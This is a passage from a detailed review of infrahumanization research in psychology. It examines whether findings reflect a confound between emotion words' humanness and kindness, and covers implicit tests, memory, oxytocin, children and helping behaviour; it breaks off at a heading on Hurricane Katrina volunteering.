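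With the unkind words included, participants attributed to every out-group less of the kind emotions, whether or not animals share them, and more arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn. They also attributed more of the unkind primary emotions to five of the six out-groups. The exception was climate change deniers, and Enock and colleagues suggest this may be because people who believe in climate change have reason to feel angry. For Muslims, criminals and opponents of vaccination, the gap between groups was no larger for secondary emotions than for primary ones. Participants attributed more secondary emotion overall to climate change deniers and to people who ignored social distancing than to the in-group.

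The result for child molesters is less clear. The gap between groups was different for secondary and primary emotions, but Enock and colleagues say this does not fit infrahumanization, because participants rated the in-group higher on both. The infrahumanization score can still be positive in such a case, since it depends on which gap is larger.

These experiments show that people assign emotions largely according to how well they think of a group, but they don't show that people care about kindness rather than pleasantness. The researchers ignored valence when they chose words for the second set, so its kind emotions are all pleasant and most of its unkind ones are unpleasant. One of the four unkind secondary words, "schadenfreude", may also have puzzled participants, since fewer than three-quarters of the people Bunce and colleagues later surveyed recognised it.

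The choice of out-groups matters more, because the theory is also meant to cover groups with no quarrel between them. Someone judging child molesters probably thinks mainly about how bad they are, which could hide any smaller effect of seeing them as less human. In each of the first six experiments, the gap between groups depended on valence, which earlier studies had not found, so these participants may have been judging groups differently from the students of 2001. Some answers also follow from how the group is defined, since a person who ignored distancing rules in April 2020 was presumably less nervous than one who obeyed them.

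Enock and colleagues defend their choice by citing a later review in which Leyens says people are especially likely to infrahumanize groups they dislike and would not want to join. Participants in every experiment also placed the out-group lower than the in-group on a picture scale from an ape-like figure to a modern human. If people openly rate a group as less evolved, one would expect them to infrahumanize it too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks infrahumanization is a milder form of open dehumanization, but it is weaker if people also use the picture scale to express dislike.

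The researchers note that these words have yet to be tested with groups defined by nationality, race or gender. They also note that contempt suggests high status, so people might not attribute much of it to the homeless. A further experiment with minimal groups again showed no sign of infrahumanization. In 2022, Enock and Over reported that secondary emotions did not predict helping once they controlled for prosociality.

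### How many studies used kinder secondary emotions

To find out how common the problem is, Bunce and colleagues collected the emotion words from earlier studies, added others, and had 600 English speakers rate the 250 terms. One group of 200 rated how much humans experience each emotion compared with other species. Another 200 rated how positive each emotion is to experience, and the remaining 200 rated how kind someone who regularly experiences it is likely to be. Using separate groups prevented answers to one question from influencing answers to another.

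Across the 250 terms, the emotions that people thought more uniquely human were, if anything, slightly less kind (r = −0.13). "Wickedness" was among both the ten most uniquely human terms and the ten least kind. The correlation depends partly on which words the team included, and they deliberately added unkind ones. Still, researchers can find unkind secondary emotions to help them separate humanness from kindness.

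Bunce and colleagues then applied the ratings to the word lists from 152 studies in 84 papers, published between 2000 and November 2022. In 151 of the studies, raters judged the secondary emotions to be more uniquely human than the primary ones, as the researchers had intended. In most of the lists, the secondary and primary emotions also differed in kindness.

| Difference in kindness | Studies | Share |
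|---|---|---|
| Secondary emotions kinder, overall or among the pleasant or unpleasant words alone | 121 | 79.6% |
| Primary emotions kinder | 25 | 16.4% |
| No significant difference | 6 | 3.9% |

The best-known studies had the problem most often. In the ten most cited papers, the secondary emotions were kinder in 21 of 22 studies. The exception was a study of the hormone oxytocin, in which the primary emotions were kinder.

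79.6% is the share of studies with unbalanced words, not the share with false results. Bunce and colleagues did not reanalyse the participants' responses in those studies. With 200 raters, even a small difference in kindness can be statistically significant. Many studies also reused a list, so a single unbalanced list can count several times. However, the average imbalance was not small: across all the studies, the difference in kindness was 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 1.58 for the intended difference in humanness.

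Balancing a list for valence often left it unbalanced for kindness. In 73 of the 86 studies that varied both valence and humanness, the difference in kindness between secondary and primary emotions differed between pleasant and unpleasant words. Secondary emotions were less kind than primary ones among the pleasant words in 25 studies and among the unpleasant words in 21, so the imbalance doesn't always favour the theory. Rohmann and colleagues, for example, included contempt among their secondary emotions but had no anger among their primary ones. This may help explain why the French and Germans in their first study showed so little gap in secondary emotions.

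The ratings are least reliable for the studies that began the field. The Spanish students in 2001 read Spanish words, but the raters judged English translations. Two of the three pleasant secondary emotions in the second experiment were translated as "felicity" and "delectation", which are among the few terms that under 75% of raters recognised. A Spanish word may sound kinder or less kind than its English equivalent, so we don't know exactly how unbalanced the original list was.

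Reviewers of both papers objected that valence and kindness are too closely related to separate. The correlation between them is 0.86 in the ratings by Bunce and colleagues, so matching a list for valence should nearly match it for kindness too. Both teams reply that height and weight are also correlated, yet some people are short and heavy. The reply is correct, and valence leaves about a quarter of the variation in kindness unexplained. The two ratings also differ for some of the words the theory relies on. For example, raters gave remorse 38 out of 100 for how positive it feels and 61 for kindness.

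The 25 studies in which the primary emotions were kinder than the secondary ones could provide a good test. In-group preference predicts that participants in those studies would give the primary emotions to their own group. If they still gave their own group the secondary emotions, kindness cannot be the explanation. Bunce and colleagues call on researchers to repeat these experiments.

### The same people with two word lists

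Bunce and colleagues then tested whether unbalanced words change the result. They asked 140 British Christians who described themselves as right-wing to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly Christians and Muslims feel various emotions. Each participant rated the emotions on two lists from earlier studies: the one with the largest overall difference in kindness between secondary and primary emotions, and the one with the smallest.

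The secondary emotions on the confounded list included adoration, compassion and concern, and the primary ones included anger, anguish and fear. On the matched list, the secondary emotions included love, hope, bitterness and shame, and the primary ones included fun, tranquillity, sadness and boredom. "Contentment" is a primary emotion on the confounded list but a secondary one on the matched list.

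| | Confounded list | Matched list |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness of secondary emotions | 67.73 | 59.39 |
| Kindness of primary emotions | 48.93 | 59.21 |
| Secondary emotions, Christians | 70.20 | 66.69 |
| Secondary emotions, Muslims | 60.61 | 62.07 |
| Primary emotions, Christians | 63.92 | 65.68 |
| Primary emotions, Muslims | 63.21 | 61.43 |

The infrahumanization scores are

Confounded list: (70.20 − 60.61) − (63.92 − 63.21) = 8.88

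Matched list: (66.69 − 62.07) − (65.68 − 61.43) = 0.37

On the confounded list, participants showed a large gap in secondary emotions and almost none in primary ones, as the theory predicts. On the matched list, the same people attributed more of both kinds of emotion to Christians, by nearly equal amounts. This resembles case B in the invented example of northerners and southerners, where a general difference between the groups produces a score of zero.

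The score of 0.37 is not significantly different from zero. The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 1.7 points, so these participants may have infrahumanized Muslims slightly, but by far less than the 8.88 points obtained with the confounded list.

The matched list was at least as strong a test of humanness as the confounded list. Its secondary emotions were 22.4 points more uniquely human than its primary ones, compared with 18.0 points for the confounded list. If the infrahumanization score rises in proportion to this difference, a score of 8.88 on the confounded list would imply about 11 on the matched list, but participants scored 0.37.

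Suppose instead that the gap between Christians and Muslims rises in a straight line with the kindness of the words. A line through the two gaps on the confounded list rises by 0.47 points for each point of kindness. For the matched list, it predicts gaps of about 5.7 for secondary emotions and 5.6 for primary ones, compared with observed gaps of 4.62 and 4.25. Kindness therefore predicts the matched results much better than humanness does, though two lists are too few to show that the relationship is linear.

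Participants could instead have been responding to pleasantness, since the confounded list seems to have more pleasant words among its secondary emotions than among its primary ones. Whether the cause was kindness or pleasantness, the result would reflect a form of in-group preference and count against infrahumanization. But if the cause was pleasantness, it would remain unclear whether kindness undermines studies whose words were properly balanced for valence. To settle this, researchers would need two lists balanced for valence, only one of which is also balanced for kindness.

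The matched list is balanced only on average. It is not among the six lists that passed the test in the literature review, which implies that its secondary and primary emotions differ in kindness among the pleasant words, the unpleasant words or both. It counts as one of the 146 unbalanced lists, yet it produced no false infrahumanization here. This is another reason not to treat 79.6% as the proportion of findings that would disappear with better words.

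The experiment shows that in-group preference can produce a large infrahumanization score in at least one real pair of groups, but it cannot show that preference produced the scores in Tenerife or Louvain. Right-wing Christians judging Muslims probably have stronger likes and dislikes than Belgians judging the French, so an unbalanced list would distort their answers more. The two lists were also the extremes among 152 studies, and an ordinary list would presumably distort the score less. Repeating the Canary Islands study with a matched Spanish list would test the original theory better than another experiment with Christians and Muslims.

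Bunce and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how common infrahumanization is, because so few studies used words that could separate it from preference. They do not claim to have falsified it. They published their ratings in a spreadsheet that lets researchers check a word list before using it. Checking kindness alone isn't enough, because a list can be matched for kindness but not for valence. This is roughly true of one existing list, which contrasts hope, empathy, guilt and despair with happiness, excitement, "scared" and "sad".

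### The reply from Vaes

Jeroen Vaes, one of the researchers who proposed the theory in 2000, has defended dehumanization research against this kind of criticism. Bunce and colleagues quote his reply as an answer to the experiments on emotions, but he was answering a separate paper on personality traits, *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics* (Enock, Flavell and colleagues, 2021). In its seven experiments on political opponents, immigrants and criminals, people attributed desirable traits to the in-group and undesirable ones to the out-group, regardless of how human the traits were.

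In *Dehumanization after all*, Vaes (2023) objects that a few fixed traits cannot represent humanness, and that people differ in which traits they consider human. He ran two experiments with the 60 traits from Enock and colleagues' pre-test, including the undesirable human ones. In each, 127 people in Britain rated how positive and how human every trait was, and how typical it was of the average UK national and of the average immigrant. The first experiment compared humans with other species, and the second with robots.

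As in his study with Paladino of northern Italians, Vaes did not sort the traits into two lists but tested whether typical traits were also human ones after controlling for valence. He did this by calculating a partial correlation for each participant. Write T for how typical a trait is, H for how human it is and V for its valence. The partial correlation is

r(TH, controlling for V) = (r_TH − r_TV × r_HV) / √((1 − r_TV²)(1 − r_HV²))

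Suppose a participant rates positive traits as more typical of the British (r_TV = 0.5) and slightly more human (r_HV = 0.2). Her ratings of typicality and humanness would then correlate at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, even if she gave no thought to humanness when judging the British. The formula subtracts this 0.1, so only a correlation above 0.1 counts as evidence that she sees the British as more human.

In the comparison with other species, the average partial correlation was 0.08 for UK nationals and −0.03 for immigrants, a highly significant difference of moderate size (d = 0.68). The difference was smaller in the comparison with robots, which is less closely related to infrahumanization. The correlations themselves are tiny, since at 0.08, how human a trait seems accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how typical it seems. Vaes points out that correlations within one person tend to be small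 because they rely on single judgments.

He did not expect participants to describe immigrants more positively than UK nationals, but on average they did, probably because, unlike Enock and colleagues, he had not restricted the sample to right-wing people. They still considered the traits typical of the British to be more human. This is the best evidence for his side, because a general preference for the in-group can't explain it when the participants preferred the out-group.

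Another version of the kindness explanation might account for these results. The difference in humanness was larger for negative traits than for positive ones, so participants thought of the British as having especially human faults. Traits such as "selfish" and "corrupt" are both human and unkind. People who think better of immigrants than of their compatriots might therefore assign those traits to the British. Vaes controlled for valence but not prosociality, so he cannot completely rule this out. But ratings of a trait's positivity probably capture some of its effect on other people, more than ratings of an emotion's pleasantness do. In the second experiment, participants' politics also changed which group they preferred but not which they saw as more human. This counts against the kindness explanation, though only 22 participants were right-wing.

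Vaes prefers another explanation, based on a 2012 study by Koval and colleagues, who found that people treat their own group's flaws as especially human. Calling a fault "only human" makes it easier to bear. If he is right, participants may have decided that selfishness is human because they see it in themselves, rather than starting with a fixed idea of which traits are human and then denying those traits to immigrants. In earlier work, Paladino and Vaes told people that certain traits were typical of either the in-group or the out-group, and people judged the same traits to be more human when the traits were said to be typical of the in-group. This fits the idea that people identify their in-group with humanity, but it differs from denying an out-group emotions that everyone already agrees are human.

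Vaes has since conceded part of the criticism. In *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) write that Over "exposes an important weakness" in measures based on lists of characteristics. However many human attributes a researcher includes, adding others might have changed the result. They recommend testing the words beforehand for the particular groups in a study, or using the correlation method. They also favour measures of brain activity that use faces instead of words, which they say avoid the problem altogether. These measures do avoid the problem of choosing words, but they record how people process a face, and a person could process a foreign face differently without believing that foreigners feel less remorse.

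Bunce and colleagues accept that studies that treat humanness as a matter of degree do not have the problem they found in sorted lists. Applying the correlation method to emotions instead of traits, while controlling for both valence and kindness, would bring the two sides much closer to testing the same thing.

### Whether kindness is part of being human

Matching words for kindness may remove part of what people mean by "human". The students who described human nature for Leyens and his co-workers mentioned sociability and morality, and people associate secondary emotions with morality. English speakers also call cruel treatment "inhuman". If people consider a group fully human partly because its members care about others, making the two lists equally kind removes some of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. In that case, the score of 8.88 on the confounded list might partly reflect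 a belief that Muslims are less human.

With this defence, the theory would lose its main claim to be distinct. Leyens and his co-workers wrote in 2001 that if people attributed secondary emotions to the in-group out of mere positivity, the finding "would lose its interest and originality". If being human includes being kind, then crediting Muslims with less compassion could mean that participants think them either less human or less nice, and researchers cannot tell which from the questionnaire. Contempt and arrogance are unattractive, but they also count as secondary emotions, so the theory predicts that people will claim them for the in-group.

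A defender of the theory could argue that "human" can mean either "found only in humans", which is what the raters judged, or "as a human being should be". Wickedness fits only the first meaning. The human essence in the theory is supposed to be superior, so it seems closer to the second. Perhaps people reserve for the in-group only the admirable part of what is uniquely human.

People may well think this way, but emotion words can hardly show it, because every word for an admirable human quality is also a compliment. To show it, researchers would need participants who like the out-group at least as much as their own group and still see it as less human. The British participants who preferred immigrants come closest, but they judged personality traits, not emotions.

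## Response times, memory, hormones and children

In the studies described so far, nearly all the participants were adults with time to think about their answers. Other researchers have timed how fast people sort words, tested what they remember, given them a hormone or questioned children. If infrahumanization appeared in all these studies, it would look less like a product of how adults fill in questionnaires. But an automatic bias isn't necessarily innate, since people can learn to do things without deliberate thought, such as reading a word as soon as they see it.

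### Sorting speeds

The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998, uses sorting speed to measure how closely people associate one set of categories with another. Paladino and colleagues adapted it to emotions. In their first experiment, Belgian students saw words one at a time on a screen and sorted each by pressing a left or right key. They practised sorting names as Belgian or North African, and emotion words as *sentiment* or *émotion*. Names and emotion words then alternated. In one task, Belgian names and secondary emotions shared one key, and North African names and primary emotions shared the other. The other task reversed these pairings.

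People find it easier to use one key for two things that seem to belong together. The theory therefore predicts faster sorting when the in-group shares a key with secondary emotions. The next table gives the average response times in milliseconds for all four experiments. The last column, d, is the difference in standard deviations.

| Participants | Out-group | Emotions | In-group with secondary | In-group with primary | Difference | d |
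|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Belgians | North Africans | pleasant | 826 | 883 | 57 | 0.66 |
| 22 students in Tenerife | North Africans | unpleasant | 759 | 800 | 41 | 0.67 |
| 21 Belgians | North Africans | pleasant | 802 | 875 | 73 | 0.85 |
| 15 French-speaking Belgians | Flemings | pleasant | 1086 | 1248 | 162 | 1.05 |

All four results fit the theory. The second experiment extends the effect to unpleasant emotions. The fourth extends it to an out-group that does not have low status, since Flemings are the majority in Belgium and have more political and economic power than French speakers.

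However, in these two experiments, unlike the other two, every participant did the task that the theory predicts is harder before the easier one, so practice alone could have made them faster on the second. Paladino and colleagues considered this safe because the order had made no difference in their first experiment, but its 32 participants were too few to rule out a modest effect. Getting used to one arrangement of keys can also slow people down when it changes, which would have worked against the theory. In the first and third experiments, half the participants did the tasks in each order, so practice can't explain those results. But both experiments paired pleasant words with North Africans, a stigmatized minority. The evidence for unpleasant emotions and for a higher-status out-group is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

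The third experiment is the best test of whether in-group preference explains the effect. The students themselves rated the primary and secondary words as equally pleasant, and the difference in sorting speed was no smaller than before. They then did the ordinary version of the test, with positive and negative words instead of emotions. They were again 73 milliseconds faster, this time when Belgian names shared a key with positive words. Students who showed a larger bias on one test tended to show a larger bias on the other, but the correlation (r = 0.37) was not significant. Paladino and colleagues suggest that the two tests may measure partly different things. But with about 20 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so the tests could equally well measure much the same preference.

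Another problem is that the secondary words tended to be kinder than the primary ones. In English translation, four of the five secondary words in the Flemish experiment (happiness, empathy, friendliness and love) are among the ten kindest of the 250 terms that Bunce and colleagues had people rate, and none of the primary words is. In the experiment on unpleasant emotions, the primary words included "cruelty" and "rage", which are among the ten least kind, while the secondary ones included guilt and remorse. The category labels may also have affected the results, because participants had them in mind throughout, and *sentiment* may sound more refined than *émotion* even if the individual words are equally pleasant.

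The test also combines four possible associations into a single number. Students may have linked Belgians with secondary emotions, North Africans with primary emotions, or both. Paladino and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify which association is responsible, so researchers cannot examine the two gaps separately as they could with a questionnaire.

Sorting speeds show that the association doesn't depend on careful reflection, and participants can't adjust them out of politeness as easily as they can adjust answers on a questionnaire. But sorting speeds cannot show that anything is innate, because the participants were adults who had lived among these groups for years. A student in Louvain, for example, had to learn that Jeroen is a Flemish name before she could associate it with anything.

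### Words for humans and animals

Emotion words are an indirect way to test whether people associate their in-group with humanity. In *Beyond secondary emotions*, Viki, Winchester and colleagues instead used words related to humans and words related to animals. Bunce and colleagues excluded such studies from their review, giving "citizen" and "mongrel" as examples of the words used.

Viki and colleagues first used the Implicit Association Test. Participants sorted words faster when in-group names shared a key with human-related words and out-group names shared one with animal-related words. In two further studies, using pencil and paper, participants were more likely to link human-related words with in-group names than with out-group names. In two more, they selected human-related words as more characteristic of the in-group in general. The result therefore did not depend on response times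 measured by computer. But people choosing words on paper have time to think, so only the first study bears on whether the association is automatic.

These studies are relevant to the weakest step in Leyens's argument, the claim that people take the essence of their in-group to be the human essence. Someone who attributes more hope to her compatriots does not necessarily think them more human, but someone who connects her compatriots with the word "citizen" and foreigners with "mongrel" comes closer to saying so. But "mongrel" is also an insult, so people who merely dislike an out-group will easily connect the word with it.

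Viki and colleagues addressed this in their last study by using both positive and negative words. Participants linked human-related words with in-group names more than with out-group names, whether the words were positive or negative. This is better evidence against in-group preference as the explanation than the sorting speeds for emotions are. But it does not settle the dispute about emotion words, because people could connect their in-group with humanity in general and still think that foreigners feel as much remorse as they do.

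Familiarity could also explain part of the result. Most of the people someone knows as a neighbour, a colleague or a husband have in-group names, so these names may bring words for people to mind more easily. Such an association would be real and automatic, but it would reflect whom someone has met rather than a belief about anyone's nature.

### Memory for unexpected pairings

In *Intergroup relations and the attribution of emotions*, Gaunt, Leyens and Demoulin (2002) tested memory instead of response speed. They gave participants materials that associated the in-group or the out-group with primary or secondary emotions, and later measured how well participants recognised those materials.

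People may recognise something because they consciously recollect having met it or because it just seems familiar. Gaunt and colleagues separated the two with the process-dissociation procedure, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby devised. In its usual form, participants study items from two sources, such as a printed list and a recording, and then take two tests. In the inclusion test, they accept any item they studied. In the exclusion test, they accept only items from the recording. A participant who recollects reading a word will therefore reject it, but one who only finds it familiar may accept it by mistake.

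Write R for the probability of recollecting a printed word and F for the probability that it seems familiar. If the two are independent, the chances of accepting the word are

Inclusion test: R + F(1 − R)

Exclusion test: F(1 − R)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R. If participants accept 70% of the printed words in the inclusion test and 30% in the exclusion test, R is 0.4 and F is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

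Gaunt and colleagues found that controlled memory was better when secondary emotions were paired with the out-group than when they were paired with the in-group, but found no such difference for primary emotions. They concluded that people attribute more humanity to the in-group.

This conclusion assumes that surprise helps memory. People often remember information that contradicts their expectations because they stop to make sense of it. For example, someone who meets a dozen butchers at a party will probably remember the one who is vegetarian. If participants did not expect the out-group to feel secondary emotions, they would have thought more about pairings of the out-group with those emotions and remembered them better.

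The result for primary emotions supports this interpretation, because it suggests that material about the out-group was not more memorable in general. But better memory is only indirect evidence of surprise. In other circumstances people remember best what fits their expectations, so a defender of the theory might have taken the opposite result as support too. The method doesn't rule out in-group preference either. A participant who thought badly of the out-group would be surprised to read that its members felt compassion, whether or not she considered compassion uniquely human.

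An advantage of memory tests is that they don't require asking participants what they think of a group. But Gaunt and colleagues report the effect in controlled, or conscious, memory, so it is not evidence that infrahumanization is automatic. The effect also doesn't show where the expectations came from, since people can learn what to expect of a group from their parents, the news or the group itself.

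### Oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone that also acts in the brain. In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), Carsten De Dreu of the University of Amsterdam and his co-workers tested whether it makes people favour their own group. Across five experiments, 280 Dutch men took either oxytocin or a placebo as a nasal spray. Neither the men nor the researchers knew who had received which.

The third experiment measured infrahumanization. National Geographic's *No love for outsiders* reports that 66 men looked at pictures of Dutch or Middle Eastern people and judged how strongly the people pictured would feel various emotions. Men who had taken the placebo attributed more secondary emotions to the Dutch than to the Middle Eastern people, and the gap was larger among men who had taken oxytocin.

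This much-cited study is unusual for its emotion words. The primary emotions were affection, pleasure, attraction, fear, exhaustion and pain. The secondary emotions were admiration, hope, surprise, embarrassment, contempt and humiliation. Bunce and colleagues found that the primary emotions were the kinder ones, so kindness would not easily explain a larger gap in secondary than in primary emotions. The list is flawed because it counts "surprise", one of the most typical primary emotions, as secondary.

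De Dreu and colleagues describe their results as in-group favouritism and, to a lesser extent, derogation of the out-group. On this view, oxytocin mostly raised the men's opinion of the Dutch, much as the Italian students who identified strongly with Italy had a higher opinion of Italians.

Even a solid effect of oxytocin would not show that infrahumanization is innate, because the hormone could strengthen a learned bias. Men who took the placebo also showed the bias, and Jennifer Bartz, another oxytocin researcher, told National Geographic that the hormone was amplifying biases the volunteers already had. The experiment could not show how they had acquired those biases.

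The effect itself is now less certain, because later studies have cast doubt on several well-known findings about oxytocin sprays. The best known was that oxytocin makes people trust strangers with more money. According to the 2022 review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to reproduce this by 2015. The senior researcher behind the original study then joined a large replication whose analysis was registered in advance. In 2020 the team reported that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Another prominent study claimed that oxytocin helps people read emotions from photographs of eyes, based on scores of about 27 out of 36 with oxytocin and 26 without. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found no effect on this test.

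Research on oxytocin and groups is more divided. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* supports De Dreu's main conclusion, that oxytocin makes people like their in-group more without changing how they feel about out-groups. But *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for an out-group's pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups when they were not competing. Marsh, Scheele and colleagues (2017), in *Oxytocin-enforced norm compliance reduces xenophobic outgroup rejection*, found that oxytocin could help counter xenophobia when combined with examples of other people's charity. Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, report that oxytocin's effect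 on people's readiness to make sacrifices for their own group depends on how their testosterone responds.

None of this refutes the experiment on emotions, which was not about trust or charity. But if the 66 men were split evenly, each group had only 33. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about 0.7 standard deviations, and early oxytocin studies of similar size have not proved dependable. Until someone repeats the experiment with more people, it is weak evidence that oxytocin affects infrahumanization.

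### Children

If infrahumanization were innate, or at least developed without much teaching, young children should show it. The psychologists Marshall Hui and Karson Kung of the University of Hong Kong review the evidence in *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation*.

Researchers have claimed to find the pattern in children as young as about six. White Canadian children aged 6 to 10 attributed more secondary emotions to White children than to Black children. Scottish children aged 6 to 11 expected their own football team to feel more secondary than primary emotions, but expected a rival team to feel both about equally. Researchers have reported similar results for Spanish football fans aged 11 and 12, and for British pupils aged 11 to 16 who described their own school and another.

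The Scottish result is less clear than it looks. The infrahumanization score can be rearranged as

(S_in − P_in) − (S_out − P_out)

The first bracket was positive and the second close to zero, so the score was positive. But it would also be positive if the children thought both teams felt equal hope and pride but the rival team felt more anger and fear.

Hui and Kung point out two further problems with the earlier studies. In most of them the secondary emotions were kinder than the primary ones, and children form preferences for their own group early, so the results may reflect that preference. The samples were also small, ranging from 20 to 109 children in the studies whose sizes they list. Even a sample of 90, if spread evenly over ages 6 to 10, would include only 18 six-year-olds, too few to say much about when the pattern begins.

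In 2026, Hui and Kung ran a larger study with emotion words matched for pleasantness and kindness. They told 235 Chinese children in Hong Kong, aged 9 to 12, about four imaginary classmates. One boy and one girl liked the toys and playmates typical of their sex. The other boy liked dolls and playing with girls, and the other girl liked toy guns and playing with boys. The children rated how often each classmate felt four primary emotions (happy, surprised, scared and sad) and four secondary emotions (pride, hope, regret and guilt), on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always).

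| Imaginary classmate | Secondary emotions | Primary emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Boy with typical interests | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| Boy who likes dolls | 1.36 | 1.75 |
| Girl with typical interests | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| Girl who likes toy guns | 1.41 | 1.66 |

The ratings of secondary emotions hardly differed. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference over the predicted bias by about 13 to 1. Other boys may not have thought of a boy who likes dolls as an out-group, since he is still a boy, but boys and girls also attributed as many secondary emotions to the other sex as to their own.

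The primary emotions did differ. Children thought that classmates with feminine interests, whether boys or girls, felt them more often, probably because of the stereotype that feminine people are more emotional. Treating the typical child as the in-group gives these infrahumanization scores:

Boys: (1.38 − 1.36) − (1.63 − 1.75) = 0.14

Girls: (1.39 − 1.41) − (1.78 − 1.66) = −0.14

Both scores come almost entirely from the primary emotions, so neither is evidence that the children denied anyone secondary ones.

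In a 2025 study, however, Hui and Kung found that children of the same ages rated classmates with atypical interests as more animal-like and used fewer words about thoughts and feelings when describing them. So children can openly rate someone as less human without attributing fewer secondary emotions to them, as Enock and colleagues found with adults.

Hui and Kung offer three explanations for the absence of infrahumanization. Earlier studies may have measured preference instead, children of this age may not yet be able to apply ideas about what is uniquely human to groups, or Chinese children may differ from Western ones. The cultural explanation seems the least likely, since other research suggests that Chinese children are especially hostile to classmates who break gender norms, which should have made any bias easier to find. The other two explanations both count against the claim that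 infrahumanization appears by age six.

The study has weaknesses too. Hui and Kung chose the words using ratings by English-speaking adults and did not check whether children in Hong Kong see regret and guilt as especially human. With only four words of each kind, one unsuitable word could noticeably change the results. They also asked how often classmates feel each emotion, so the answers may partly reflect what the children think happens to those classmates. Testing the same matched words with rival football teams in Scotland would allow a fairer comparison with the earlier results.

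Positive results from such a study would show that the bias starts early, but not that it is innate. By the age of six, children have had years to learn which team their family supports and what people around them say about other races. The method cannot be used with children young enough to have learned little about groups, because participants must understand words such as "guilt".

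## Effects on helping and discrimination

Infrahumanization theory predicts that people who attribute less hope, remorse and other secondary emotions to an out-group will also treat its members worse. Demoulin and colleagues reason that people see secondary emotions as belonging to their own group, so an outsider who expresses one should get a colder response than an in-group member who uses the same words. Some researchers have tested this by varying what a stranger says or what people read about a group. Others have only checked whether people who attribute more secondary emotions to a group are also more willing to help it, which can't show that one causes the other. In most of these studies, people only stated what they would do.

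### Replies to a misdirected e-mail

In *The lost e-mail*, Vaes, Paladino and Leyens (2002) tested whether people are kinder to a stranger who expresses a secondary emotion. In two experiments, French speakers read an e-mail that began with either a primary emotion, such as anger, or a secondary one, such as disappointment. In one experiment, those who read the e-mail with a secondary emotion stated stronger intentions to help the sender.

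In the other experiment, the researchers sent an e-mail asking a particular researcher for scientific help to hundreds of wrong addresses, and studied the replies that pointed out the mistake. They counted uses of the informal *tu* and the formal *vous*, and found that replies were "nicer" when the e-mail expressed secondary emotions. The recipients presumably thought the request was real, so the experiment measured behavior and not just intention, but it shows only a friendlier tone. It also doesn't show discrimination, because the sender always belonged to the in-group.

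In *On the Behavioral Consequences of Infrahumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and colleagues (2003) added an out-group. Staff at Belgian universities received a misdirected e-mail from a researcher at either a university or a private firm. The table gives the average solidarity score of the replies, with higher scores for friendlier replies.

| Sender | Primary emotion | Secondary emotion |
|---|---|---|
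| University researcher (in-group) | −0.96 (25 people) | −0.18 (28 people) |
| Researcher at a private firm (out-group) | −0.67 (24 people) | −1.13 (30 people) |

When the e-mail expressed a secondary emotion, the university researcher got friendlier replies than the firm's researcher, by about 0.8 standard deviations. When it expressed a primary emotion, the difference was not significant. Demoulin and colleagues say that secondary emotions increased solidarity with the in-group sender and decreased it with the out-group sender. The increase, about 0.6 standard deviations, is significant, but the decrease, about 0.4, is not, so the experiment does not show that expressing a secondary emotion hurt the out-group sender.

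In-group preference alone does not explain this pattern, because the university researcher would then have received a friendlier reply whichever emotion he expressed. Perceived niceness, at least in its simplest form, does not explain it either. A disappointed person may seem nicer than an angry one, which could explain the 2002 results, but the firm's researcher should then also have received a friendlier reply for expressing disappointment.

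A more ordinary explanation is that people welcome it when a colleague confides in them but find it presumptuous when a company's employee does the same. This does not require them to think that people in private firms are less human, which would be an odd belief for a university lecturer. People may also doubt the outsider's sincerity. In a 2004 study by Gaunt, Leyens and Sindic, participants read an essay in which the writer described often feeling a certain emotion. They generally took the essay at face value, even when they knew that the writer had not chosen the topic. They took the lack of choice into account only when an out-group member described a secondary emotion.

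### Copying, approaching and avoiding

The other three experiments of 2003 took place in Italy and used a more obvious out-group. Each participant read an account in which either Marco, an Italian, or Almad, a Nigerian, described his past week, mainly in terms of either primary or secondary emotions. In two of the experiments, participants also estimated how many letter As appeared on a screen, and could see the man's estimate. The researchers measured how far each participant's estimate was from his.

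In the experiment where participants read about both men, their answers after accounts that used secondary emotions were on average 44.6 away from Marco's estimate and 65.6 away from Almad's, a gap of about 1.25 standard deviations. After accounts that used primary emotions, the distances were 47.9 and 56.4. This gap still favoured Marco by about half a standard deviation, so its falling short of significance does not show that conformity to the two men was "equivalent", as Demoulin and colleagues call it. Participants probably conformed more to their compatriot anyway, and secondary emotions seem to have increased the difference.

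The last experiment measured movement. Three keys were lined up towards the screen, and participants rested a finger on the middle one. In one round they pressed the key nearer the screen when they saw Marco's picture (approach) and the key further away when they saw Almad's (avoidance). In the next round they used the opposite key for each picture.

| Response, in milliseconds | After primary emotions | After secondary emotions |
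|---|---|---|
| Approach Marco | 998 | 850 |
| Avoid Almad | 939 | 816 |
| Approach Almad | 937 | 919 |
| Avoid Marco | 944 | 918 |

Participants approached Marco and avoided Almad faster when the men had described secondary emotions. Vaes and colleagues conclude that people act against the out-group as well as withholding benefits from it. But both of the faster responses come from the same round. If participants found that round's combination of keys easier, perhaps because they liked Marco, both responses would have been faster even without any particular urge to avoid Almad. Pressing a key 120 milliseconds sooner is also very different from mistreating someone.

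In a related study, researchers tested whether participants took another person's point of view by asking them to draw an E on their own foreheads. People who take the other person's point of view draw the letter so that the other person can read it. Participants did this more readily for an in-group member who expressed secondary emotions than for an out-group member who expressed the same emotions.

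### Volunteering after Hurricane Katrina

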